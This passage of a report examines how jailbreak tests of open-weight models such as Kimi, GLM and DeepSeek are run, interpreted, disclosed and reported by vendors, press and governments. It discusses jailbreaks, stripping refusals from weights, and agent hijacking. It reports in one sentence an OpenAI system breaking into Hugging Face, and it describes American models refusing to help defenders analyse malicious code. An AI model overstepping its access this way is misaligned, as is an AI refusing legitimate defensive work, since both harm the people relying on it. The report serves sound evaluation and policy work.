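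FAR.AI's test could contradict a claim about refusals. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* reports that Moonshot made such a claim about earlier Kimi models, telling the security firm Mindgard that internal evaluations had generally shown a high refusal rate. A compliance rate of 0.3% on direct requests would fit that statement, and so would a rate of 99.4% under attack if Moonshot's evaluations used only direct requests. The model's configuration also matters here, as Agarwal found with the older K3.

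### What outsiders can verify about a loss of skill

An outside team can test the released K3.1 Pro, but it can't repeat Moonshot's comparison unless the company shares the version trained without the data removal. Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3 wouldn't isolate the effect of the removal, because K3.1 Pro also received much more training of other kinds. That training raised its exploit scores overall, even though the removal presumably held them back.

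A team could still check the company's broader claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This requires running all the models on the same exploit benchmark, with the same tools and number of attempts. The closed models' safeguards must be switched off or at least accounted for, because a model that refuses the tasks will look less skilled than it is. The team could also fine-tune K3.1 Pro on ordinary security material and test it again, because a reduction in skill protects much less if it is easy to reverse.

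American and British government institutes had already tested the older K3 and reported its skill and safeguards separately, which suits such checks. According to NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Someone who read only the finding on safeguards might overestimate the danger, while someone who read only the finding on skill might assume that K3 would refuse to help.

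Results on one exploit test don't carry over to another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the same institutes ran K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. K3 never executed arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. Moonshot's test, on which K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, also required arbitrary code execution. Some of the difference must reflect progress between the two models, but the vulnerabilities and the hint in Moonshot's test may have made its tasks easier.

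More developers are making claims like Moonshot's. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. As their title suggests, a proposed Chinese ban on exporting offensive cyber technology gives these companies a reason to emphasise the cuts.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

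When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in summer 2026, it offered the model through its own services but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During that time, selected security partners could try the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company published the weights in August.

Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai had deliberately trained its model to find vulnerabilities. In the company's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws and had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them.

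Z.ai's tests also gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the institutes found that it never executed arbitrary code. These results can both be true, because arbitrary code execution is the most severe outcome and the benchmark's overall score presumably gives credit for lesser ones.

The benefit of a delay is harder to check than a test score. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public, so anything the two weeks achieved had to happen before then. The delay could have helped by letting the company change the model or by giving others time to prepare. Ding and Anderson mention security reviews and warnings to organisations with vulnerable systems. This suggests that at least some of the benefit came from giving others time to prepare, which testing the model can't measure.

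An outsider can test whether Z.ai strengthened the safeguards in the model itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit tasks with no stated purpose. A team could run the same 40 prompts on GLM-5.3's downloaded weights, using CAISI's settings and judge. If GLM-5.3 still refused none of the ten, the released model would be no more cautious about such tasks than its predecessor, although it is far better at them. Testing Z.ai's hosted service as well would show whether the company had put its new controls in the weights or only in a filter that people who download the model don't get.

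## From a jailbreak rate to a judgement of risk

Any controls Z.ai trained into GLM-5.3 protect only the copies nobody modifies. This is true of every open-weight model, so a tester who has measured a jailbreak rate still has to work out how much that rate matters when people can change the model.

### The case for ignoring the rate

A jailbreak gets around a model's refusals, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers refusal training often easy to reverse with access to the weights. CAISI (2026) attached a similar warning to its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2. People who host an open-weight model themselves can therefore get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

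Getting past a model's safeguards is cheap. An automated draft from the newsletter LLL reported that a red-teamer needed under $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5%. Some attacks need no training. The one in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* used the same short text for every request, across all the types of threat that FAR.AI tested.

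Only one person has to remove a model's refusals, because others can then download the result. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) describes a pilot in which his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Two were copies of open-weight models that third parties had stripped of safety training and posted on mainstream download sites. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley doesn't give the rates for the unmodified versions, so we can't tell how much removing the safety training changed compliance.

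Suppose one model has an attack success rate of 5% and another 90%. Once copies of both are online with their safeguards stripped out, people who use those copies will get harmful answers from either. On this view, the difference Cisco found between R1 and Llama was temporary, because anyone could edit either model.

The same reasoning supports FAR.AI's call for test results from before and after a developer adds safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that people can recover the pre-safeguard version of an open-weight model with minimal effort. The results from before the safeguards are therefore a better guide to the capabilities a determined attacker will have.

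The argument has two weak points. First, removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. Hadley describes the process as uncertain for the largest models, although LLL reported that K2.5 kept its core capabilities. Second, large models are hard to run, and few people could run Kimi K3 at home. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, which would disappear once somebody offered a copy without refusals as a hosted service.

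### People who use the model as released

Most people probably use open-weight models without modifying the weights, whether through a host, through a business's product, or by running their own copy. The hardware that the largest models need makes this likely, but it remains an assumption without usage figures, which a jailbreak test can't supply.

In a made-up example, 1,000 people each ask a model for something harmful. As released, model A complies with 5% of harmful requests and model B with 60%, but copies of either model with the safeguards removed always comply.

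| Who uses what | Harmful answers from A | Harmful answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 use the released model, 100 a stripped copy | 145 | 640 |
| 100 use the released model, 900 a stripped copy | 905 | 960 |

A's better refusals prevent nearly 500 harmful answers in the first case but make almost no difference in the second. The example also counts every harmful answer equally. If the few people capable of a serious attack all use stripped copies, then even in the first case A and B pose about the same risk of such an attack, which is the risk that worries governments most.

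Refusals do seem to affect casual misuse. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. A one-line lie was therefore enough to undo much of the protection. Protection also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

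Hadley thinks the reply underestimates stripped models. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer technology that is accessible, cheap and simple. He answers that a stripped model on private hardware is all of these, with no account, no logging and no company able to cut off access. His argument is more convincing for a small model that runs on a laptop than for K3. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which at least 11 AI tools were used as operational assistants, but the article doesn't break these down by type of model. The case for refusals would be stronger if most of the plotters used ordinary hosted chatbots, and Hadley's would be stronger if many used stripped copies.

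Jailbreak rates are most clearly useful to businesses that offer an open-weight model through their own chat window. If a company doesn't modify the model, a rate measured with text prompts is close to the risk it runs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper on testing open models with and without safeguards, warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. A company might train a model on its own customer-service records and then offer it to the public without knowing that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. The jailbreak rate for the original weights would no longer apply, so the company should repeat the test on its own version.

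A tester should therefore state whether a rate describes customers who can only send text or people with a private copy.

### Whether the answers are correct

Someone with a private copy will get answers, so the danger depends on whether those answers are any good, which most judges can't tell. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which studies a defence that makes a stripped model give wrong answers to dangerous questions, tested whether the FORTRESS checklists could detect wrong answers. The researchers automatically falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost any credit. Even allowing for the small sample, the checklists would probably miss at least 85% of such falsifications (the exact 95% interval for the share they would catch is 0% to about 14%).

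FORTRESS still works as a test of refusals, because its checklists test whether certain content is present, and a model that supplies that content has failed to refuse. But R1's high risk score can't show that R1 would have given a criminal working instructions, because a confident answer with every quantity wrong could have scored the same.

Measuring correctness directly is hard too. In the paper on pre- and post-mitigation testing, the researchers used both open-ended and multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry. The open-ended scores showed no clear trend, and the researchers were less confident in them as a measure of dangerous ability. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they only test whether a model recognises the right answer, and an attacker needs a model that can produce it. A team without specialists can pair its jailbreak test with a public multiple-choice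 test in the same subject, and report the multiple-choice score as evidence of knowledge rather than proof that any particular answer would work.

Judging whether a response is useful also requires reading past its first sentence. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About one in five of the responses that opened with a refusal (15 ÷ 72) gave the user what they had asked for. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would have counted those responses as safe.

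### What the model adds

Researchers call the help a model adds "uplift", which Hadley defines as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. A confident but nonsensical answer gives no uplift, and even a correct answer may give none if the same facts are on the first page of a web search.

Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to each prompt, collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded how much each response added. By this measure, around a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. 43% of responses were not full refusals, so roughly a quarter of those added little or nothing to what a search would return. An attack success rate would have counted many of these as successes.

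Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave technically accurate operational content. One such answer was enough for a model to be counted, so a longer test would have counted more models, much as a best-of-K rate rises with K. The 27 also include the two stripped copies. Hadley doesn't explain who checked the technical accuracy, and he recommends wider use of the benchmark, which he runs.

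He also objects to treating uplift as a single decisive piece of information. A model may give someone drifting towards violence no instructions but still encourage them, correct a misunderstanding or improve their reasoning about which target to choose, and these effects can add up over a long conversation. This is plausible, but his pilot could not test it because each prompt got one answer and no follow-up.

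The baseline for uplift includes the open-weight models already in circulation as well as search engines, because an attacker can use both. A new model's uplift is what it can do beyond that baseline, so an estimate of it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A model that adds a lot when it is released in June may add nothing by December if better ones are available to download by then.

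### Capability and safeguards, reported separately

A model's capability limits how much uplift it could give, and its refusals affect how much of that uplift an ordinary user will get. Hadley recommends measuring the two separately, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that has dangerous knowledge but refuses. Recent American and British government assessments do this for cyberattacks.

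CAISI tested exploits and jailbreaks, and also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI's tests placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

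Refusals hardly affected AISI's measurements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, and the testers simply asked again a few times.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and again reported its safeguards separately from its skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got just over halfway through the attack on the simulated company network on average, and completed it in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average, so K3 extended what people could do with a downloaded model. The most capable closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

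One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the institutes can't say how reliable K3 is. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, an attacker can start again after a failure, and AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so the one complete success matters more to such an attacker than the average.

A report that covers only safeguards can make an open-weight release seem safer than it is. If a very capable model refuses 99% of harmful requests, its jailbreak rate looks reassuring, but someone with a copy whose safeguards have been removed can use its full capability. Releasing that model could be more dangerous than releasing a weak one that never refuses.

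One way to measure this directly is to disable a model's refusals and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how adversaries could disable some of the model's safety behaviour and measures the harms of the result. Hadley wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try removing its model's safeguards and publish the results. He says he knows of no major release for which a developer has done so, though OpenAI's study seems to be at least a partial counterexample.

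Outside teams can run such a test too, but it takes more skill than a jailbreak test and creates a file that the team must keep secure. A quick test can instead use the capability results from a government assessment, provided that assessment covers the same weights.

### Mindgard and Moonshot, July to September 2026

A tester who finds a serious weakness also has to decide whom to tell and when. Mindgard, a British AI security company, faced this decision in July 2026, when it found that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also give unprompted recommendations on other harmful topics, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

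Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was discussing the findings with Mindgard and was conducting an internal review. In an email asking Mindgard for more information, Moonshot said its model had a high refusal rate in internal evaluations.

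Moonshot's claim and Mindgard's finding can both be true, as with K3.1 Pro. The news reports give no success rate or number of attempts, so the public evidence shows that the jailbreak worked but not how often. A tester who gets a reply like Moonshot's should ask how many requests the company tried, whether any were disguised, and whether a service filter was on.

Nobody has shown that the answers were dangerous. Mint reports that the researchers did not establish whether the information on weapons or assassinations would work. According to Știrile ProTV, Mindgard argues that the safeguards should have kept the models out of such conversations anyway. That is a reasonable complaint about the safeguards, but headlines about bioweapons advice suggest that Mindgard found the answers to be dangerous. Showing that would require evidence that the answers were correct and provided uplift, which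 Mindgard didn't collect.

Garraghan defended publication by saying that Mindgard had told Moonshot first and had left out the essential details of the method. Mindgard also had something to gain, since it sells red-teaming and software that protects AI systems while they run. Two months earlier, it had publicly disclosed an unrelated flaw in the coding tool Cursor in a post, *Cursor 0day*, whose title calls full disclosure "the only protection left". Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason to want a second team to confirm the Kimi finding privately, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

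The first email to Moonshot was sent on 27 July, the day the company published K3's weights, and all the coverage understated how much that date matters. Even if Moonshot had answered within the hour, it could no longer have changed the K3 files that people were downloading, and K2.6 had been public for months. AISI and CAISI had published their warning about K3's safeguards on 23 July, when the company could still have delayed the release. A tester with access to a hosted model before its weights are released should therefore report any serious finding at once, even if the write-up isn't finished.

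### What a host can fix

Mindgard's two main claims about K2.6 call for different fixes. The first is that the jailbroken model gave harmful advice. The second is that hackers might use the model to run code on the computers that run it and connect to the internet, which could turn the service into a base for cyberattacks. Mindgard said it was confident of the second claim, but the coverage doesn't describe a demonstration.

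The company running the service can deal with the second problem by limiting what code the model may run and which sites it may reach. It can also add a filter against the jailbreak, watch for suspicious use, ban accounts, switch to a newer version or take the model down.

A fix by Moonshot protects only Moonshot's users. Other hosts running K2.6 have the same weights and may have no filter. A tester should therefore tell the largest hosts as well as the developer, because those hosts can protect far more people than the developer can alone. Hadley goes further and argues that hosts should have a duty to check on customers who run stripped models at scale.

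Downloaded copies keep the weakness, which changes the usual reasoning about when to publish its details. Security researchers often publish a software flaw's details once a fix is available, because users can then update. Open-weight models don't update automatically, so a published jailbreak could keep working for years on every old copy and every host that hasn't added a filter.

Withholding the working text of a jailbreak protects businesses that have built chatbots on the model, because their customers can paste in a jailbreak but can't alter the weights. It doesn't stop skilled attackers who have the weights, since they can remove the model's refusals instead. Publishing the type of attack, the access it needs and its success rate still gives readers nearly everything they need to judge the model.

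### When a result expires

A test result describes one system under certain attacks, as scored by one judge. When any of these changes, part of the result usually still holds.

| What changes | What expires | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a fine-tuned version | every rate, and any capability score, for the new version | all results for the old weights, which people may still be running; the prompts and attacks, for reuse |
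| A changed service filter | rates measured through that service | rates measured on the weights alone; the model's capability |
| A new host | any assumption that the old host's rates apply to the new one | the old host's own rates; results from the weights, if the new host runs them at the same precision and settings |
| A new class of attack | claims that the model resists attack in general | direct-request rates; rates for the old attacks; every jailbreak already found |
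| An error found in the judge | the rates and rankings that depend on that judge | the saved answers; jailbreaks that people verified |

The quickest way to start testing new weights is to rerun the attacks that worked before. *Security Stress Test* found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro that an old jailbreak can still work on a new release. If none of the old attacks works, the new version needs a full test.

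A host can change a filter without telling anyone, so a company that relies on a hosted model should keep a small fixed set of requests and rerun it every month or so. Some answers will differ by chance. If the service hasn't changed, a request is as likely to switch from refusal to compliance as the other way. If six requests switch, the probability that they all switch in the same direction by chance is only about 3% (2 × (1/2)⁶). The company should choose the requests without looking at earlier results. If it kept only those that the model had refused, every switch would be towards compliance, and an unchanged service could look as if it were getting worse. The set should also include harmless requests, because a stricter filter may first show up as refusals of those.

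Agarwal's tests of two configurations of Kimi K3 suggest that a model is worth retesting when it moves to a new host, even if its name stays the same.

The discovery of a new class of attack matters more for a model that tested well than for one that tested badly. If a model already failed on 98% of requests, another way to break it hardly changes the assessment of its risk. If it failed on only 2%, that figure is still correct for the old attacks, but it is no longer good evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak. The tester can run the new attack on the same requests and publish the two rates together.

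Judge errors are the easiest problem to fix, provided the tester saved every answer in full. A new judge can score the saved answers without rerunning the model, even if the original service no longer exists. Sometimes the judge has made no error and only the claim has to change. After *Fool's Gold*, a FORTRESS score is still evidence of how much of the requested content a model provides, but anyone who cited it as evidence that a model gives accurate weapons advice should withdraw that claim.

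## How vendors, the press and governments use the results

People who quote a test result seldom mention the test's conditions. Journalists wrote headlines about Cisco's R1 test within days, and American officials later used similar tests to argue against Chinese AI. Writers describing the results added untested claims and left out the testers' published comparisons.

### Cisco's advice and Cisco's product

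In its R1 post, Cisco told companies to protect AI models with third-party guardrails. Cisco sells AI security software called AI Defense, and the post twice describes its test method as similar to that product's. One commenter thanked Cisco for a "real life demo on Cisco AI solution".

The sales message is more explicit in the November 2025 study of eight open-weight models. Chang and colleagues ran their attacks with AI Validation, a part of AI Defense, and say their findings are meant to show "the value of professional AI security solutions". Their advice to companies includes third-party guardrails on model inputs and outputs.

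Cisco recommends guardrails, but neither publication reports a test with one switched on. The best support for its advice comes from DeepSeek, whose own filter cut the rate of unsafe answers R1 gave to disguised questions from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly by rejecting the conversation. A company considering a guardrail should ask the vendor to run the same attacks with and without it, and to report how many harmless requests it blocks.

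The analyst firm theCUBE Research repeated Cisco's sales pitch for third-party guardrails and added that 30% of AI cyber incidents involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Cisco tested R1 with harmful requests from the user, so its results provide no evidence about prompt injection.

### The claim about cheap training

Cisco suggested in a post that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training "may have compromised" R1's safety. Later in the same post, it wrote without the hedge that R1's small budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security". Tangermann quoted the second version in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*.

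The claim combines three possible causes, and each would need different evidence.

- **A small budget.** Cisco repeated a reported training cost of about $6 million for R1. To show that low spending weakens safety, a tester would need models that differ in cost but received similar safety training. The one comparison in Cisco's chart that bears on this points the other way, because Meta is one of the world's richest companies and its Llama did almost as badly.
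- **The training methods.** Cisco blamed distillation as well as reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning. To look for their effect, it could have run the same search on V3 and on R1-Zero, a version of R1 reportedly trained by reinforcement learning alone, both of which DeepSeek had released.
- **Little work on safety.** One reader objected that "compromised" implies the methods damaged R1's safety, when DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into it. Evidence for this would come from the amount and kind of safety training, which only DeepSeek could supply.

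Cisco tested only finished models, so it couldn't tell these causes apart. Distillation is the least likely cause, because DeepSeek used it only to make the smaller models and it can't have affected the full R1.

The cause of DeepSeek's safety weakness matters to anyone choosing a model. If reasoning training itself damages safety, buyers should expect the same weakness in every reasoning model, but if DeepSeek did too little safety training, another developer could use the same cheap methods and avoid the problem.

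### How the vendors' findings have held up

Vendors test new models quickly. Cisco published its results eleven days after R1 was released. The US government's evaluation, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, followed eight months later. A company deciding in February 2025 whether to use R1 in a chatbot had little to rely on besides the vendors' tests.

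Testers with no security products to sell have since reached the same basic conclusion. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's later V4-Pro at least 98% of the time in *Security Stress Test*. Chinese researchers have been just as critical, including the team from Beihang University and 360, a company that sells security products. DeepSeek's own results for the unfiltered model agree with theirs.

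Cisco's central finding, that attacks could overcome R1's refusals, has held up well. Its explanation of the cause has less support, and the sharp contrast it drew between R1 and other leading models is fair for only some of those models.

### What the headlines left out

Dyos's Fortune headline reported that researchers had a 100% success rate "against Chinese AI startup DeepSeek". The only other rate in his article is 26%, for o1-preview, so a reader would conclude that American models resist about three quarters of such attacks. But Cisco's chart also put Llama, another American model, at 96%.

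Other journalists did report the Llama figure, but further down in their articles. It appears in the third paragraph of Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* and near the end of Tangermann's piece. Fisher mentioned that Cisco had tested the rivals in the same way, under a headline about researchers who "shred" DeepSeek. The headlines of TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and Capacity Media's article also name only DeepSeek. None of these six headlines mentions an American model, although a headline saying that Meta's largest model had failed on 48 requests out of 50 would have been just as accurate.

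Nationality is only part of the reason. R1 was also the biggest technology story of the week, while Llama 3.1 was half a year old. Cisco had also drawn the contrast itself, in a statement that Dyos, Tangermann and Fisher all quoted. It said R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which showed "at least partial resistance", although Llama resisted only two requests.

Some articles also mixed in other complaints about DeepSeek. Dyos described how its chatbot avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Tangermann and TechRadar mentioned a database that DeepSeek had left exposed. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither is evidence about jailbreaks. The exposed database is also not a risk for chats with R1 on a user's own hardware, because those chats aren't stored on DeepSeek's servers.

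### Objections from Cisco's readers

Readers commenting under Cisco's post made several points that the news coverage missed. One said that, according to the graphic, Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better", which is right about Llama and partly right about GPT-4o. Another thought the model's national origin was the only new thing about the result, but this overlooks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which resisted most of the attacks.

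A second group of readers disputed whether refusals are desirable. Some called the test a benchmark of self-censorship, and others argued that developers who build on a model may prefer one with fewer restrictions and add their own. An attack success rate cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what a model should do. Hall describes a case that supports these readers in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. In summer 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial American models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model.

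In the most useful comments, readers asked whether the harmful answers were correct, how to reproduce the results and how many real attacks of this kind had occurred. The post doesn't answer these questions. One reader asked Cisco to include a list of limitations next time, because such evaluations "can lead to wrong conclusions".

### American officials and Chinese models

Jailbreak tests played little part in the first major congressional case against DeepSeek. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, slanting its answers towards propaganda and training on unlawfully obtained material. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* lists four main findings, none of which is a jailbreak result, although Cisco's test had been public for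 more than two months.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation put jailbreak rates in an official document. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its findings did not cover foreign AI in general, which includes models from France's Mistral. The trade site MeriTalk then used Lutnick's verb, "dominate", in its headline.

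CAISI probably didn't test all the models in the comparison behind the quote under the same conditions, which is a common weakness. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, but CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights. It probably reached those two through hosted services, where any filters would have made them look safer. The gap between 94% and 8% is still too wide to dismiss for that reason, especially since one of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight.

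In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes a letter that cites "federal testing" as finding that leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones. If the chairmen meant CAISI's 2025 evaluation, they stretched a result about DeepSeek to cover other Chinese companies.

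The chairmen argued that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, then repackage them "without equivalent safeguards". Their argument resembles Cisco's claim about cheap training. A high jailbreak rate would show that a model's safeguards are weak, but not that distillation was the reason.

A week earlier, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security had shown House members and staff a "jailbroken" AI in a closed session. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the researchers warned that extremists increasingly use models with safety guardrails removed. That warning applies to open-weight models from any country.

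The chairmen's language was more measured by July. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that firms choose Chinese models for their capability, price and flexibility. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. Jailbreak rates can help identify which uses need extra protection under such a policy.

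### Proposals to test within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants official tests to be much faster. CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious national security challenges. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, summarises a proposal for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking (tricking a model that acts on a user's behalf into following an attacker's instructions). An introduction to the translation describes the report as a product of confrontational thinking that readers should approach critically.

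Three days is long enough to check whether known jailbreaks work on a new model, but it leaves little time to label a sample of answers by hand or test more than one configuration. An assessment of Chinese releases alone would also lack a comparison group. If the government reported that a new Qwen model failed on 80% of requests, readers could not tell whether that was unusual for an open-weight model. Running the same tests on American releases would provide that comparison and take little extra work.

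A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) has a similar imbalance, since it would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### The November 2026 report and its proposed ban

The chairmen published their report on 20 November 2026. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories among the report's sources.

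The chairmen's foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) bases its cybersecurity case on model capability rather than jailbreak rates. An unnamed American developer had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and NIST had called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The chairmen add that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

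This is a better basis for judging risk than a percentage from a jailbreak test, because it covers skill, removable safeguards and a real incident. But safeguards could also be removed from an open-weight version of the American alternative that the committees want to build. Only the report's other arguments, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, can support a preference for American open models.

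The report's fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and suspects that the same is true of any AI system. He has a point, because good results in ordinary tests can't refute a claim that those tests would miss the danger. Supporters of the claim need to offer other evidence, such as a hidden behaviour found in one of these models or a comparison showing that ordinary tests miss more in Chinese models than in American ones.

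DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the hashes of the model's files and uses overlapping guardrails. These precautions make sense for a model from any country.

The wording became stronger again in the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report says China has a strategy to expand global "dependence" on its models, while the press release's headline claims that China is trying to get American companies "addicted".

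### When the tested products are American

Two days before the chairmen's report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards of the American services Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. In less than 12 hours, each service produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

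GAO was more careful than most vendors. It checked the plans with experts and through its own research, withheld the methods, and identified the platforms only as A to D in the detailed results. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details of the plans had come from. The test shows that determined people can get past the safeguards of all four services, but not how much the services contributed to the plans.

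GAO's title and MeriTalk's headline describe the four products as "common platforms" and "AI platforms", without identifying them as American. Fortune's headline had described DeepSeek as Chinese, and MeriTalk's headline about CAISI's evaluation said that "American AI" dominated. A reader who saw only these headlines would connect failure with China and success with America.

### Tests that favoured Chinese models

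Vendor tests don't always rate Chinese models as worse. Holistic AI rated a MiniMax model level with Claude on safety, and in November 2026 the Israeli company A Security found Chinese models better at attacking web applications. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 against five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A program generated web applications with planted vulnerabilities and realistic defences, so no model could have seen them in training. Each model then ran the same system of four attacking agents on 100 leads, three times.

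| Model | Vulnerabilities found per run | Found at least once in three runs | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | not reported, but below 100% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |

This result measures capability, and it could support opposite headlines, because a model that finds most of a website's flaws is useful to both the site's owner and an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the closed models all fared worse, but Gemini matched GLM-5.3's rate per run. Each test environment contained 14 vulnerabilities, and 93% and 86% correspond to finding 13 and 12 of them, so DeepSeek led by one vulnerability if a run covered only one environment.

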